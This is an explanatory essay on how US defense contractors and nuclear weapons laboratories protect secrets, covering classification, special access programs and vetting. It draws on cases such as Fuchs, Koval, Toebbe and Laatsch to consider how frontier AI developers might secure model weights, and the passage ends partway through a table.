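# What Defense Contractor and Nuclear Laboratory Security Programs Show About Protecting AI

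## Who holds the secrets and how governments protect them

Industrial and laboratory security is the system of laws, oversight and daily practices that protects US military secrets held by private companies and contractor-run nuclear weapons laboratories. It took its modern form in the 1940s. Since then, its main opponents have been the intelligence services of the Soviet Union, Russia and China, whose successes have led to a long public record of court cases, inquiries and reforms. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, have reason to study that record. Much of what they own is in model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and a thief who copies the file can run the model on suitable computers.

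### Why contractors hold them

For its first 150 years, the United States had no large permanent arms industry. Private manufacturers made arms during wars and returned to civilian trade afterward. In *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a study written for Congress, Nicastro (2024) reports that 37 of the 48 major arms contractors of the Civil War had left the business by 1870, and that 17 of the 19 artillery plants built for the First World War had closed by 1920.

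The Second World War changed this pattern. The government worked with private firms to convert, enlarge or build thousands of factories, and built a smaller number of its own for goods that industry was poorly placed to make, such as high explosives. The Cold War then kept the factories busy. By the end of the 1950s, government-operated plants made less than a tenth of American defense equipment. A firm that designs a radar has to know how it works, so as private firms took on design work, they also came to hold the secrets.

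As a result, a very large number of companies and workers hold secrets. Nicastro cites a trade association's count of 59,678 companies and 1.1 million workers in 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics together account for about 30 percent of the $445.1 billion that the Department of Defense committed to contracts in fiscal 2024. But more than 70 percent of the companies that do business with the department are small. About 12,500 contractor facilities have government clearance to handle classified information. Comparing that number with the count of companies suggests that four in five suppliers, or more, have no cleared site. The comparison is rough because one company may run several cleared sites and the two counts come from different years. Lighter rules apply to whatever the suppliers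 without cleared sites know about a weapon, even the dimensions of a bracket.

The weapons laboratories follow a different model, in which the government owns Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia and hires a contractor to run each one. The University of California began running Los Alamos during World War II and, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, ran it alone for most of the next 75 years. Triad National Security, a partnership of the university, Texas A&M and the Battelle Memorial Institute, now runs it, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026). Corporations set up for the purpose run the other two. Under federal purchasing rules, research centers of this type exist to meet a special long-term need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well.

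The Department of Energy owns the laboratories, but contractors carry out 90 percent of its mission, according to its Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026). Contractor staff even do the daily work of separating secret from non-secret information. In *Protecting knowledge*, Gibson and Lunn (2026) describe trained Los Alamos employees who identify classified material and review the laboratory's documents to keep protected information from getting out. These employees apply decisions that government officials have already made, a task known as derivative classification.

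### Who oversees whom

Two departments divide the supervision. The Department of Energy is responsible for the weapons laboratories, mainly through NNSA, an agency within it that Congress created after a run of Chinese espionage cases in the 1990s. NNSA awards the operating contracts and can end them, as it did with Triad's predecessor at Los Alamos after a series of safety and management failures. The Department of Defense is responsible for the defense industrial base, the companies that design and make equipment for the military. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees the cleared facilities. (The secretary of defense has used "Secretary of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.)

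The FBI investigates suspected espionage at both laboratories and companies, and the Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute. Neither manages the guards, networks or personnel files at those sites. A small office in the National Archives, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), writes the rules that every agency must follow when handling classified information.

Some of these responsibilities overlap. Naval reactor work, for example, comes under both NNSA and the Navy. A single leak also usually involves several organizations: a contractor's employee notices something odd, a department's counterintelligence staff look into it, the FBI opens a case, and prosecutors then need permission from the agency that owns the secret to show it in court.

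### What counts as a secret

Ordinary classified information is information that an authorized official has decided to protect on national security grounds, such as Navy research on finding submarines by radar. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the official must find that the government owns the information, controls it, or had it produced; that it belongs to a listed category, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods; and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage that the official can identify or describe. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage".

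Restricted Data rests on a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* repeats the Act's definition, which covers all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Warhead drawings qualify, and so does the design of a submarine's reactor. A new warhead sketch falls under the Act from the moment someone draws it, without an official having to decide that it is secret, unless the government has removed that subject from the category. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". The definition also covers information that the government neither owns nor controls.

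Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is the lowest of these tiers and by far the most widely spread. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) covers unclassified information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls on it. The National Archives' *Controlled Technical Information* lists engineering drawings, specifications and source code with military or space uses as examples. The rules bind federal agencies directly but companies only through their contracts, so a supplier's duties depend on what the contracting agency wrote down and passed on. ISOO (2026) reminded agencies in September that they must tell each prime contractor which of the information they hand over is CUI and how to recognize CUI in its own work.

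Controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not include information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was made for it. An AI developer's unpublished training method, developed at its own expense for its own product, would therefore not be CUI. It would also not be covered by ordinary classification rules unless the government came to own or control it.

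Lighter handling makes CUI an easier target. DCSA's contractor guide, *CUI 101* (2022), calls it "the path of least resistance for adversaries" and warns about the loss of CUI in aggregate. A thief who collects enough harmless-looking drawings may be able to reconstruct an aircraft's design. The executive order addresses the same problem by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the whole reveals something that the parts do not.

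To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. A clearance is the government's finding that someone is eligible for access. People who work with Restricted Data, for instance, need what the Department of Energy calls a Q clearance. A need to know means that an official has determined that the person requires that particular information for an authorized government task. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on aircraft engines is therefore not entitled to see a submarine's sonar data. Special access programs add stricter rules for the most sensitive work.

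The order requires agencies to give access to no more people than the mission needs, but also to make classified information as accessible as possible to everyone who qualifies. Every program has had to balance these two requirements, usually under pressure from people with a deadline.

### How states get them

Foreign states have obtained American secrets by three broad routes, and a control that blocks one of them may do nothing about the others.

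The oldest route is the insider, a person with authorized access who steals what they are trusted with. Foreign intelligence services recruit some insiders, and others volunteer. Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, held a Q clearance and smuggled out reactor design data on printed pages over several years. According to a review of nuclear secrecy cases by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, he and his wife Diana then tried to sell the material to Brazil. Toebbe got past background checks, need-to-know rules and searches at the door, which are all meant to prevent insider theft.

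Hackers working for a state can break into a company's computers from abroad without help from anyone inside, and they may copy files from many companies in the same month. Clearance checks don't screen them because they never apply for a job. Network intrusion also threatens small suppliers, which human spies seldom targeted. Few intelligence services would spend years cultivating a clerk at a parts maker, but trying the firm's passwords takes little effort.

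The third route is open contact through visits, conferences, hiring, consulting and publication. Much of this contact is legal and useful to both sides, which makes it hard to police. The FBI accused Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked under contract for the national laboratories, of passing Restricted Data to Chinese scientists in 1985 and later disclosing secret submarine radar work in lectures in China. Allen Ho, who held no clearance, recruited American nuclear experts for nearly twenty years to help a Chinese nuclear company, at the company's expense and without the government authorization that the Atomic Energy Act requires. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. Publication stays open partly because the executive order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

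Real cases combine these routes. Lee was an insider who disclosed secrets in a lecture, and a foreign host may use a friendly visit to judge whether a guest is worth recruiting. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because it shows what a given control could have stopped.

### Four tests for a security program

"Did it work?" is too coarse a question for programs that nearly all suffered losses. Four narrower ones do better.

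1. Did the program prevent the theft? Prevention means that an adversary who tried, or would have tried, came away with nothing. In the Toebbe case the pages left the building, so the controls there failed this test whatever happened afterwards.

2. Did it delay the theft? Most military secrets lose value with age. The executive order builds this in: officials who cannot name an earlier date normally mark a document for declassification after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is more sensitive, with exceptions that include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A control that costs an adversary five years may have protected most of what a ten-year secret was worth, and much less of a warhead design.

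3. Did it detect the theft, and how soon? An owner who knows of a loss can change the design, warn the people who rely on it, or feed the thief false material. Twelve years separate Peter Lee's 1985 disclosures from the case against him. It also matters who did the detecting, since a program deserves little credit for a tip from outside.

4. Did it limit what one theft yielded? Need to know is chiefly a device for this. It assumes that some cleared people will betray their trust and tries to ensure that each can betray only a part.

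A security program can do badly on one test and well on another, and it can also look good by luck. In the Toebbe case, the program neither stopped the thief nor noticed him. Brazil passed the thief's offer to sell secrets to the FBI, which ran a sting operation for months before arresting the couple. The thief went to prison.

### Why the record is biased

The evidence for all four tests comes from cases that were discovered and made public, which are not a fair sample. The public record omits thefts that nobody noticed and spies who gave up after looking at a laboratory's defenses, so it leaves out both the worst failures and the best successes. CSIS examines six breaches of nuclear secrecy over three decades, but that number is not a rate of theft. A fall in it could mean that security improved or that spies got better at avoiding detection.

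The discovery of spies has depended heavily on events outside the security programs. American codebreakers exposed several of the wartime atomic spies by reading Soviet cables years after the thefts, and defectors gave away others. The US government learned in 1995 that China had design information on the W-88, a modern American warhead, when a Chinese agent gave the CIA a document containing it. His motive remains unclear, and the unclassified record still does not show how China got the information. CSIS judges that the FBI would probably never have heard of the Toebbes had they approached China or Russia. Nobody can check that judgment, but it fits the pattern. The known cases over-represent spies who chose the wrong buyer or whose handlers' own secrets leaked.

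Agencies also shape what the public hears. A trial may force an agency to confirm a secret in open court. In Peter Lee's case, the Navy held back evidence for fear of drawing attention to its submarine program, and he took a plea deal that brought a fine, community service and a year in a halfway house. His light sentence is therefore a poor measure of how much he gave away. Embarrassment gives agencies another reason to withhold information. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely tell when they have done so.

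Other incentives push estimates of loss upward. Prosecutors who want a long sentence, security offices that want a larger budget, and members of Congress who want to fault an administration all have reason to describe the damage as grave. The damage assessment, the official study of what an adversary could gain from a breach, usually stays classified, so outsiders must weigh the claims of interested parties. A documented failure is therefore fairly good evidence that a control can fail in that way, but a decade without reported failures does little to show that the control held unless evidence from the adversary's side, such as a defector's account or an opened archive, supports that conclusion.

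## Restricting access: compartments and special access programs

The need-to-know rule limits what one disloyal person can take, but only if someone decides in advance who needs what. A compartment records that decision as a list of names, and anyone not on the list has no access, whatever clearance they hold. The American practice took shape in the Manhattan Project during World War II.

### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

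General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, recalled making certain that everyone "thoroughly understood his part in our total effort" and nothing more, according to a memoir excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2025). Supervisors told workers only what their jobs required, and workers could not discuss their jobs with anyone else, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Travel between the project's sites required Groves's permission.

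Every worker, from physicist to construction hand, signed a pledge of silence, but Groves did not think pledges were enough. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes his fear that stray phrases, bits of knowledge, and names or places might give secrets away. Someone who knows only one part of a bomb can let slip only that part, and a listener needs many slips to work out the whole. Groves also thought that limiting what each person knew kept people at their own work.

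Scientists who were used to open discussion resented the restrictions. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that weekly colloquia and other exchanges between groups were essential for solving hard problems. In 1944, for example, one group found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the gun-type bomb that other groups were designing around it. The laboratory dropped that design for plutonium and reorganized around a different one within weeks. If groups had shared the finding only through supervisors, the change would probably have taken longer.

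Groves and Oppenheimer settled on a compromise. *Documents from Restricted Data*, a collection by Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, includes a memo in which Oppenheimer tries to find a middle ground between Groves's compartments and the full exchange that most of the scientists wanted. The Army had built the isolated laboratory because it considered universities, the main sites of earlier fission research, too porous to control. With a fence around the whole site, Groves could tolerate more talk among the senior scientists, but only inside it.

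The people who had to design the bomb as a whole in effect shared one large compartment, so a spy among them could learn about work well beyond his own. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both passed information to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

Elsewhere, the project kept its secrets less well than its reputation suggests. Aftergood (2014) found more than 1,500 leak investigations in a newly declassified volume of the project's official history. That number could reflect careless staff, alert investigators, or both. American and foreign newspapers also printed stories about atomic bombs during the war. According to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Army's work on an atomic weapon was an "open secret" among politicians and journalists in Washington shortly before Hiroshima. However, knowing that a bomb project exists is much less useful than knowing how to build a bomb, and later programs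 treated the two as separate secrets.

### Creating a special access program

Aftergood traces several practices of later secret programs to the Manhattan Project, including hidden budgets, cover stories for secret sites, and telling Congress very little. Presidents and Congress have since set rules for each of these practices.

Under the executive order on classification, only the director of national intelligence, the heads of a few departments (such as Defense and Energy), and their deputies may create a special access program. Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code governs what the Department of Defense must tell Congress about these programs. The department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), Directive 5205.07, applies both the order and the statute. It allows a special access program when the threat to specific information, or the information's vulnerability, is exceptional and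 normal security for its classification level would not be enough. A statute can also require a program.

A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), sets out the procedure:

1. An office that wants the protection asks the department's Special Access Program Central Office to open a project.
2. Within 45 days, it submits a plan. The plan describes the information in plain language, explains why ordinary controls are insufficient, proposes whether to admit that the program exists, and sets criteria for ending it.
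3. A working group of security directors from the armed services and Pentagon offices decides where the information belongs. Most new secrets are supposed to go into existing programs that protect similar ones.
4. The deputy secretary of defense decides on protection for anything "new and novel". Before the department creates a new umbrella, the name for a top-level group of programs, it must notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days.

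A project that gets no decision within 210 days goes to termination unless an official grants a waiver. Senior officials must also review every program each year to decide whether it still needs the protection. On paper, the procedure therefore requires those who want more secrecy to justify it. But the reviewers are insiders, and outsiders can seldom tell how often they deny the protection.

Programs come in three types, which differ in who may know about them.

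| Type | What outsiders may know | Who in Congress may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That the program exists, but not its classified details | Members of the defense committees and a few of their staff |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing, not even that it exists | The same people |
| Waived | Nothing, as for other unacknowledged programs | Each committee's chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager |

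The intelligence committees have similar access, but only to programs that the secretary or deputy secretary designates as intelligence-related. The secretary can waive standard reporting after finding that the reporting would harm national security. Under an earlier version of the instruction, the department could tell only eight senior members of Congress about a waived program, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Members' personal staff cannot access any special access program.

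### Reading people in

Someone already in the program has to nominate a candidate for access and explain what he or she would contribute. The nominee must normally hold a final Secret or Top Secret clearance and be enrolled in continuous vetting, which checks records between formal investigations. A government employee with authority over access then approves or rejects the nomination.

Some programs also cap the number of people who have access. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) allows them to assign a fixed number of places, called billets, by organization and job. Security officers and system administrators count toward the cap. To add an engineer, a manager must find an open billet or persuade someone to create one, so managers have to keep asking who needs access.

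An approved nominee must sign an agreement before a security officer explains what information the program protects and how to protect it. The official term for this is "indoctrination", and people in the field call it "reading in". Members are subject to random polygraph examinations on counterintelligence questions, and anyone who refuses one is immediately suspended. Members are debriefed when they leave the job or will be away for more than 180 days without a continuing need for access. They must still keep the information secret after the debriefing unless the government releases them in writing.

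Under the current rules, a person with access to a program also gets access to the programs beneath it, unless the central office makes an exception. This makes small compartments less effective, because an official with access at the top can see nearly all the programs. A thief would get far more by stealing from that official than from a junior engineer, who may see only one group of programs.

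### Rooms, networks and cover stories

Access lists do little good if people on different lists share an office. The department must accredit each facility before anyone handles special access material there. When two programs share a facility and some staff belong to only one, the manual requires separate compartmented areas within it. Some approved areas may be used only for discussion and temporary processing, not for storage.

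Computers holding the material need their own authorization and must meet security standards for national security systems, the government's category for its most sensitive networks. The department collects and destroys the equipment when it goes out of service.

An unacknowledged program also needs an innocent explanation for its people and buildings. On the Manhattan Project, the physicist Niels Bohr went by "Nicholas Baker". In the 1980s, the Air Force unit that secretly flew the F-117 stealth aircraft also flew the much older A-7 attack jet, so it had a public reason to exist. The current instruction still allows "formalized cover protections" for some contractors, whose paperwork can then stay out of the usual government contracting system.

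DCSA has until now inspected many contractors' special access work. Under the 2024 instruction, the armed services and other parts of the department must take over these inspections by July 2029, using their own security offices. This may reduce the number of people who know about a program, but it also ends inspection by an agency outside the organization that runs it.

### The cases on record

The F-117 is the usual example of success. It first flew in June 1981, and the Air Force did not admit it existed until November 1988. The secret was never complete, because the Carter administration had announced in 1980 that the United States was developing stealth technology, and rumors of a stealth fighter soon followed. In 1986, a toy company sold a model kit of the supposed aircraft. The kit had smooth curves, whereas the F-117 had flat panels, so the company had learned of the plane without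 learning its shape.

The public's ignorance of the F-117 is poor evidence of what the Soviet Union knew. The 1991 Gulf War provides better but still weak evidence. Iraq's air defenses, many of which were Soviet-built, failed to shoot down a single F-117, which is consistent with the Soviet Union not having found and shared a working defense in time. But an enemy can know how a stealth aircraft works and still be unable to track it.

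Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at Northrop, which was developing the B-2 stealth bomber. In late 1984, he tried to sell documents on stealth technology to the Soviet Union, but the men he met were FBI agents posing as Soviet officers. He received a life sentence the next year. The program kept outsiders away from the documents but did not stop an employee who had a reason to handle them. Cavanagh was caught because he looked for a buyer, as was Jonathan Toebbe, the Navy engineer who offered reactor secrets to Brazil.

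Locked rooms can't protect what people know after they leave, and a debriefing can remind them of their obligations but can't erase their knowledge. Noshir Gowadia helped design the B-2's propulsion system at Northrop, which he left in 1986. Between 2003 and 2005, he traveled to China and helped design an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect. Much of what he sold was expertise he had gained decades earlier. A jury in Hawaii convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison.

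The most recent case involves Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, which looks for disloyal employees. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to special access programs, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. In March 2025, he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified material. The FBI began its operation after a tip, the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information to foreign government* reported. Laatsch had attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out. Investigators identified him from details he had left visible, ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports, citing court records.

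An undercover FBI agent then wrote to Laatsch, posing as a representative of the foreign government. Over the following weeks, cameras at the agency recorded him writing notes at his desk, tearing them from the pad and folding them into his socks. On May 1, he left a thumb drive containing nine typed documents in a park. Agents arrested him on May 29, after he had sent more. He wanted citizenship in the other country and said that he did not need "material compensation", according to Gokmen (2026), a reporter for Anadolu Agency. He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026. Under the plea agreement, he will recommend at least 11 years in prison, and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18. A judge will sentence him in January 2027.

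Copying by hand gets around controls on printing and downloading. Toebbe also carried paper past the guards. As Laatsch told his supposed contact, his job gave him access to several collections of classified information. People who run computer systems or look for insider threats often need access across compartments, so their accounts can undo much of the separation. The engineers who maintain the servers holding an AI developer's model weights pose a similar risk. Counting administrators toward a program's cap, as the 2025 manual does, at least makes this exposure visible.

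Eight of the nine documents on the thumb drive contained Top Secret information from the intelligence agencies' own system of compartments, known as sensitive compartmented information. News accounts do not describe any of them as special access material. The extra barriers around special access material may have stopped Laatsch from taking it, or he may never have tried. The agent had also steered him toward particular subjects, which makes his choice of documents harder to interpret.

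### What compartments cost

Two separate programs can pay for the same work because the staff of each may not know what the other's staff have learned. The instruction directs officials to prevent duplication between programs, but only the few people with access to both can check for it.

The A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, led to the best-known dispute over this problem. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing it as a special access program under a fixed-price contract. After Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it in January 1991, the companies argued in court that they had needed stealth knowledge the government already had from earlier programs, and that the government had withheld it. The government disputed this. In 2011, the Supreme Court left the claim undecided because trying it would have exposed military secrets. Nobody without access to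 classified information can say how much of the A-12's trouble came from relearning what other engineers already knew.

Critics also charge that the A-12's secrecy weakened oversight. In April 1990, Cheney told Congress that the program was in reasonable shape. Within about two months, the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and could not absorb the extra cost. A Navy inquiry later found that managers had seen signs of trouble and had not reported them to their superiors. Special access rules reduced the number of auditors, cost analysts and congressional staff who could have challenged the optimistic reports. But the rules were probably not the main cause of the program's problems, since open programs also overrun their budgets and the fixed-price contract gave both sides a reason to delay bad news.

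Today's rules keep the number of overseers small. A contractor needs the central office's approval to give special access material to members of Congress or their staff, so an engineer who thinks a program is failing has few people to tell. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can have staff given access for specific projects, but the central office normally consults the chair and ranking member of the defense committees first.

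Hiring takes longer as well. A new employee must get a clearance, then be nominated and approved. Managers decide case by case whether to admit someone with an interim clearance. Some programs will accept a recent approval from a comparable program, but the more restrictive strategic enabler programs will not. A contractor's employee can normally keep access in a new position only if that position supports the same contract. An experienced engineer may therefore sit idle or do other work while waiting for approval.

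Secrecy can also make a weapon less useful. The F-117's crews flew mainly at night while the program was secret, and the Air Force acknowledged the plane partly so that crews could fly by day and train with other units. Commanders also cannot plan to use a capability they have not been told about, so the 2024 instruction requires program offices to tell war planners about a capability once the offices expect it to have an operational effect within 36 months. They must also nominate it for use in war plans at least 18 months before it is due to enter service or as soon as tests show that it works, whichever comes first.

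The same reform groups similar secrets under shared umbrellas. For many programs, it requires approving officials to consider whether a candidate could help related programs collaborate, but it bars them from considering this for strategic enabler programs. The department has in effect accepted Oppenheimer's argument for part of its secret work and kept Groves's rule for the rest.

### Whether compartments work

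Supporters of compartments can cite the F-117, and critics can cite Cavanagh and Gowadia. These examples can't establish a success rate, because the public record omits both programs that remain secret and thefts that were never detected. The known failures also skew toward amateurs such as Toebbe, Cavanagh and Laatsch, who all volunteered secrets and ended up dealing with undercover FBI agents.

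The cases are better evidence about particular weaknesses. A compartment gives little protection against someone on its access list, and none against a former member disclosing what they remember. The argument that compartments limit damage is stronger because it follows from how they work. A person cannot hand over a design they have never seen, so each person can disclose only a limited amount if the compartments are really separate and few people have access to many of them. Information about how often actual programs meet those two conditions is mostly secret.

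The Manhattan Project shows that early judgments of a program's secrecy can be misleading. According to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Army praised its own secrecy so freely in 1945 that Groves got into trouble over stories that revealed too much about counterintelligence methods. Officials did not yet know about the Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

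## Vetting people: the atomic spies of wartime Los Alamos

Historians now know of four people who spied for the Soviet Union inside wartime Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. A fifth spy, George Koval, worked at two other Manhattan Project sites, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio. The project had accepted all five as trustworthy, so none of them had to break in.

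### How the project cleared people

The civilian committees that ran early American uranium research had to obtain a security clearance for every employee. When the Army took over in 1942, it kept routine checks and also had its counterintelligence agents look more closely at anyone whose record was worrying or too thin to judge. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, these people were typically scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from areas under Axis control.

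Accounts differ on who did the routine checks. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the FBI rigorously checked every worker for a criminal history or links to Axis sympathizers. But the press report *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information* carried a 1950 statement by Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the FBI had investigated no bomb project employees from March 1943 until January 1947. Both accounts could be true if the FBI only searched its files while the Army made the inquiries. Either way, a check for Axis links would not have picked out an American communist.

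The government standardized vetting only after the war, when the new Atomic Energy Commission was about to hire thousands of civilians. One of General Groves's intelligence officers then proposed a formal questionnaire on loyalty and personal history for every applicant, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and the history of clearance designators* (2014).

Groves admitted members of the British scientific mission to Los Alamos on their government's word. British officials in Washington had assured him that British security had cleared all of them before they sailed. After the mission's head, James Chadwick, intervened, Groves also admitted Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the mission who had refused to take British or American nationality.

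Groves also made exceptions for people he could not replace. He recalled that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the goal of completing the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount." The best-known case is Oppenheimer, who had given money to communist-supported causes in the 1930s and whose wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. When he took charge of Los Alamos in early 1943, he had only an interim clearance.

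That June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Pash listed replacing him as an option, but recommended warning him that the government knew about his past and giving him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered the clearance in July and called Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project." At a hearing in 1954, Groves said his security officers had reported that they "could not and would not clear him," according to *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

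Groves therefore knew the risk he was taking with Oppenheimer, and Army agents accompanied Oppenheimer almost everywhere. The project made no such decision about the five spies, because nobody had recognized them as risks.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist, fled to Britain after the Nazis came to power because his Communist Party activism had made him a target of the Gestapo. In 1941, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted him for bomb research at Birmingham, since most competent theorists were already busy with other war work. The authorities hesitated to clear Fuchs and told Peierls not to tell him what the work was about. Peierls replied that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what they were trying to do. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls as writing, "In the end he was cleared." The same page cites a Soviet intelligence file that dates Fuchs's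 spying from August 1941, so he was already an agent when Britain vouched for him to Groves.

At Los Alamos, Fuchs learned the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives compress a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. He passed on detailed information about the design and data on separating the type of uranium needed for the other bomb. The National Counterintelligence Center says that in June 1945 he first handed over what he had learned at Los Alamos. But a cable from Moscow discussed his uranium data on April 10, so some of his material had arrived earlier.

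McMahon's committee heard that Fuchs had sympathized with communism since his youth, and that most of his relatives were party members or supporters. American officials missed this warning because they relied on the British check and did not look into his politics themselves. Fuchs stayed free until decrypted Soviet cables led investigators to him in 1949.

### Theodore Hall and David Greenglass

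Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and became the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He had been a communist and a labor organizer in college, which a few interviews on campus might have revealed. In 1944, at 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. According to the Department of Energy, the data he supplied on the plutonium bomb was "an important supplement and confirmation" of what Fuchs gave. The confirmation reassured Soviet officials that the design was not an American deception. According to a May 1945 cable, Hall also described methods of separating uranium.

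Greenglass was an Army sergeant and machinist with no scientific standing. He made models of the explosive lenses that compress the plutonium core, and he gave the Soviets a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. He and his wife had belonged to the Young Communist League. He spied with the help of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of Soviet agents in New York. The FBI reached him in June 1950 through Harry Gold, a courier who had collected material from both him and Fuchs.

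### Oscar Seborer

The public did not know about Seborer until Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, pieced his story together from a few dozen pages in a huge release of FBI files. He joined the Army in October 1942. Because he had studied electrical engineering, the Army assigned him to its Special Engineer Detachment, which sent technically trained soldiers to the Manhattan Project. He worked at Oak Ridge and had moved to Los Alamos by December 1944, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy*. At the first atomic test, in July 1945, he was in a unit that measured ground shock.

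Seborer's family was deeply involved in the communist movement. One brother belonged to the party, and his sister held administrative posts in its New York branch. Another brother worked for Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading agency in New York. Needleman later said he had been the link between Seborer and a Soviet contact.

It is unclear how much Seborer gave away. Needleman claimed that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb," and the Soviet government awarded him the Order of the Red Star in 1964. But Soviet intelligence headquarters wrote in 1947 that his group "had hardly been used." Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have given information to a different Soviet intelligence service before 1945, which would explain the contradiction, but the evidence is circumstantial. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs "by far" the most damaging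 of its wartime spies.

In the same 1947 message, officers in the United States were asked to find out whether the agent could get back into Los Alamos. Seborer applied for a civilian job there that May and withdrew a month later, for unknown reasons. He then worked at a Navy sonar laboratory, and left the country in July 1951. The FBI first heard of his spying in late 1954, from Jack Childs, an informant high in the American Communist Party whom Needleman trusted.

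### George Koval

Koval was a trained agent of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Born in Sioux City, Iowa, he moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, earned a degree in Moscow and became a Soviet citizen. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* recounts that he arrived in San Francisco on a small tanker in October 1940 and walked through the control point with the captain's family. He used his real name in New York but told people that he was a native New Yorker, an orphan and an only child.

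The Army drafted him in 1943, sent him to college for technical training and then assigned him to Oak Ridge. His biographer, Ann Hagedorn, cannot say exactly how he got that assignment, according to The Forward. As a health physics officer, he measured radiation all over the site. The job gave him a top-secret clearance and close contact with the scientists, and he used his leave to meet his handlers in New York, according to a CIA-published review (2021) of Hagedorn's book. In June 1945, the Army moved him to Dayton, where a plant was making polonium for the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in the plutonium bomb.

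Koval reported on the production of polonium and its shipment to Los Alamos. In 2007, the Russian defense ministry's newspaper claimed that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb followed a "recipe" he had supplied. The newspaper was celebrating an award to a Russian hero, so the claim calls for some caution. Koval wrote that he had received no high awards on his return, left the Soviet army as a private and struggled to find work. He blamed the antisemitism of the time and his foreign background, which could have held back even a very valuable spy.

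Anyone who checked Koval's story could have found several warning signs. He had no New York accent, and one classmate took him for an Iowan. He never seemed to do his homework, because he already had a degree. Neighbors in Sioux City remembered him talking openly about communism, but the FBI didn't interview them until the 1950s. In the 1930s, the editor of a communist newspaper in New York had told readers about visiting the Kovals in their new home in the Soviet Union. Koval sailed for France in October 1948 and never came back.

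### Motives and detection

Money mattered little to these spies. Hall told his Soviet contact that no country except the Soviet Union could be trusted with the bomb, and that the Soviets should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. Fuchs later accepted payments, but he said he took them to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that Soviet officers used money to bind agents to them. Hagedorn says in The Times of Israel's *He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance* that Koval acted partly from communist conviction and partly to protect his family in the Soviet Union. Checking for debts or sudden wealth would therefore have been of little use.

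Only Fuchs and Hall clearly offered their services, although atomic spies have a reputation as volunteers. Greenglass and Seborer came to spying through relatives and family friends, and the GRU planted Koval. Family ties also made it harder for spies to stop. Fuchs's sister helped him meet his courier, and Greenglass could not turn himself in without exposing his wife and his sister's husband.

All five kept their secret until after the war.

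| Spy | Spying by | Suspected of spying | Publicly named | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | 1950 | Decrypted cables |
| Hall | 1944 | 1950 | 1995 | Decrypted cables |
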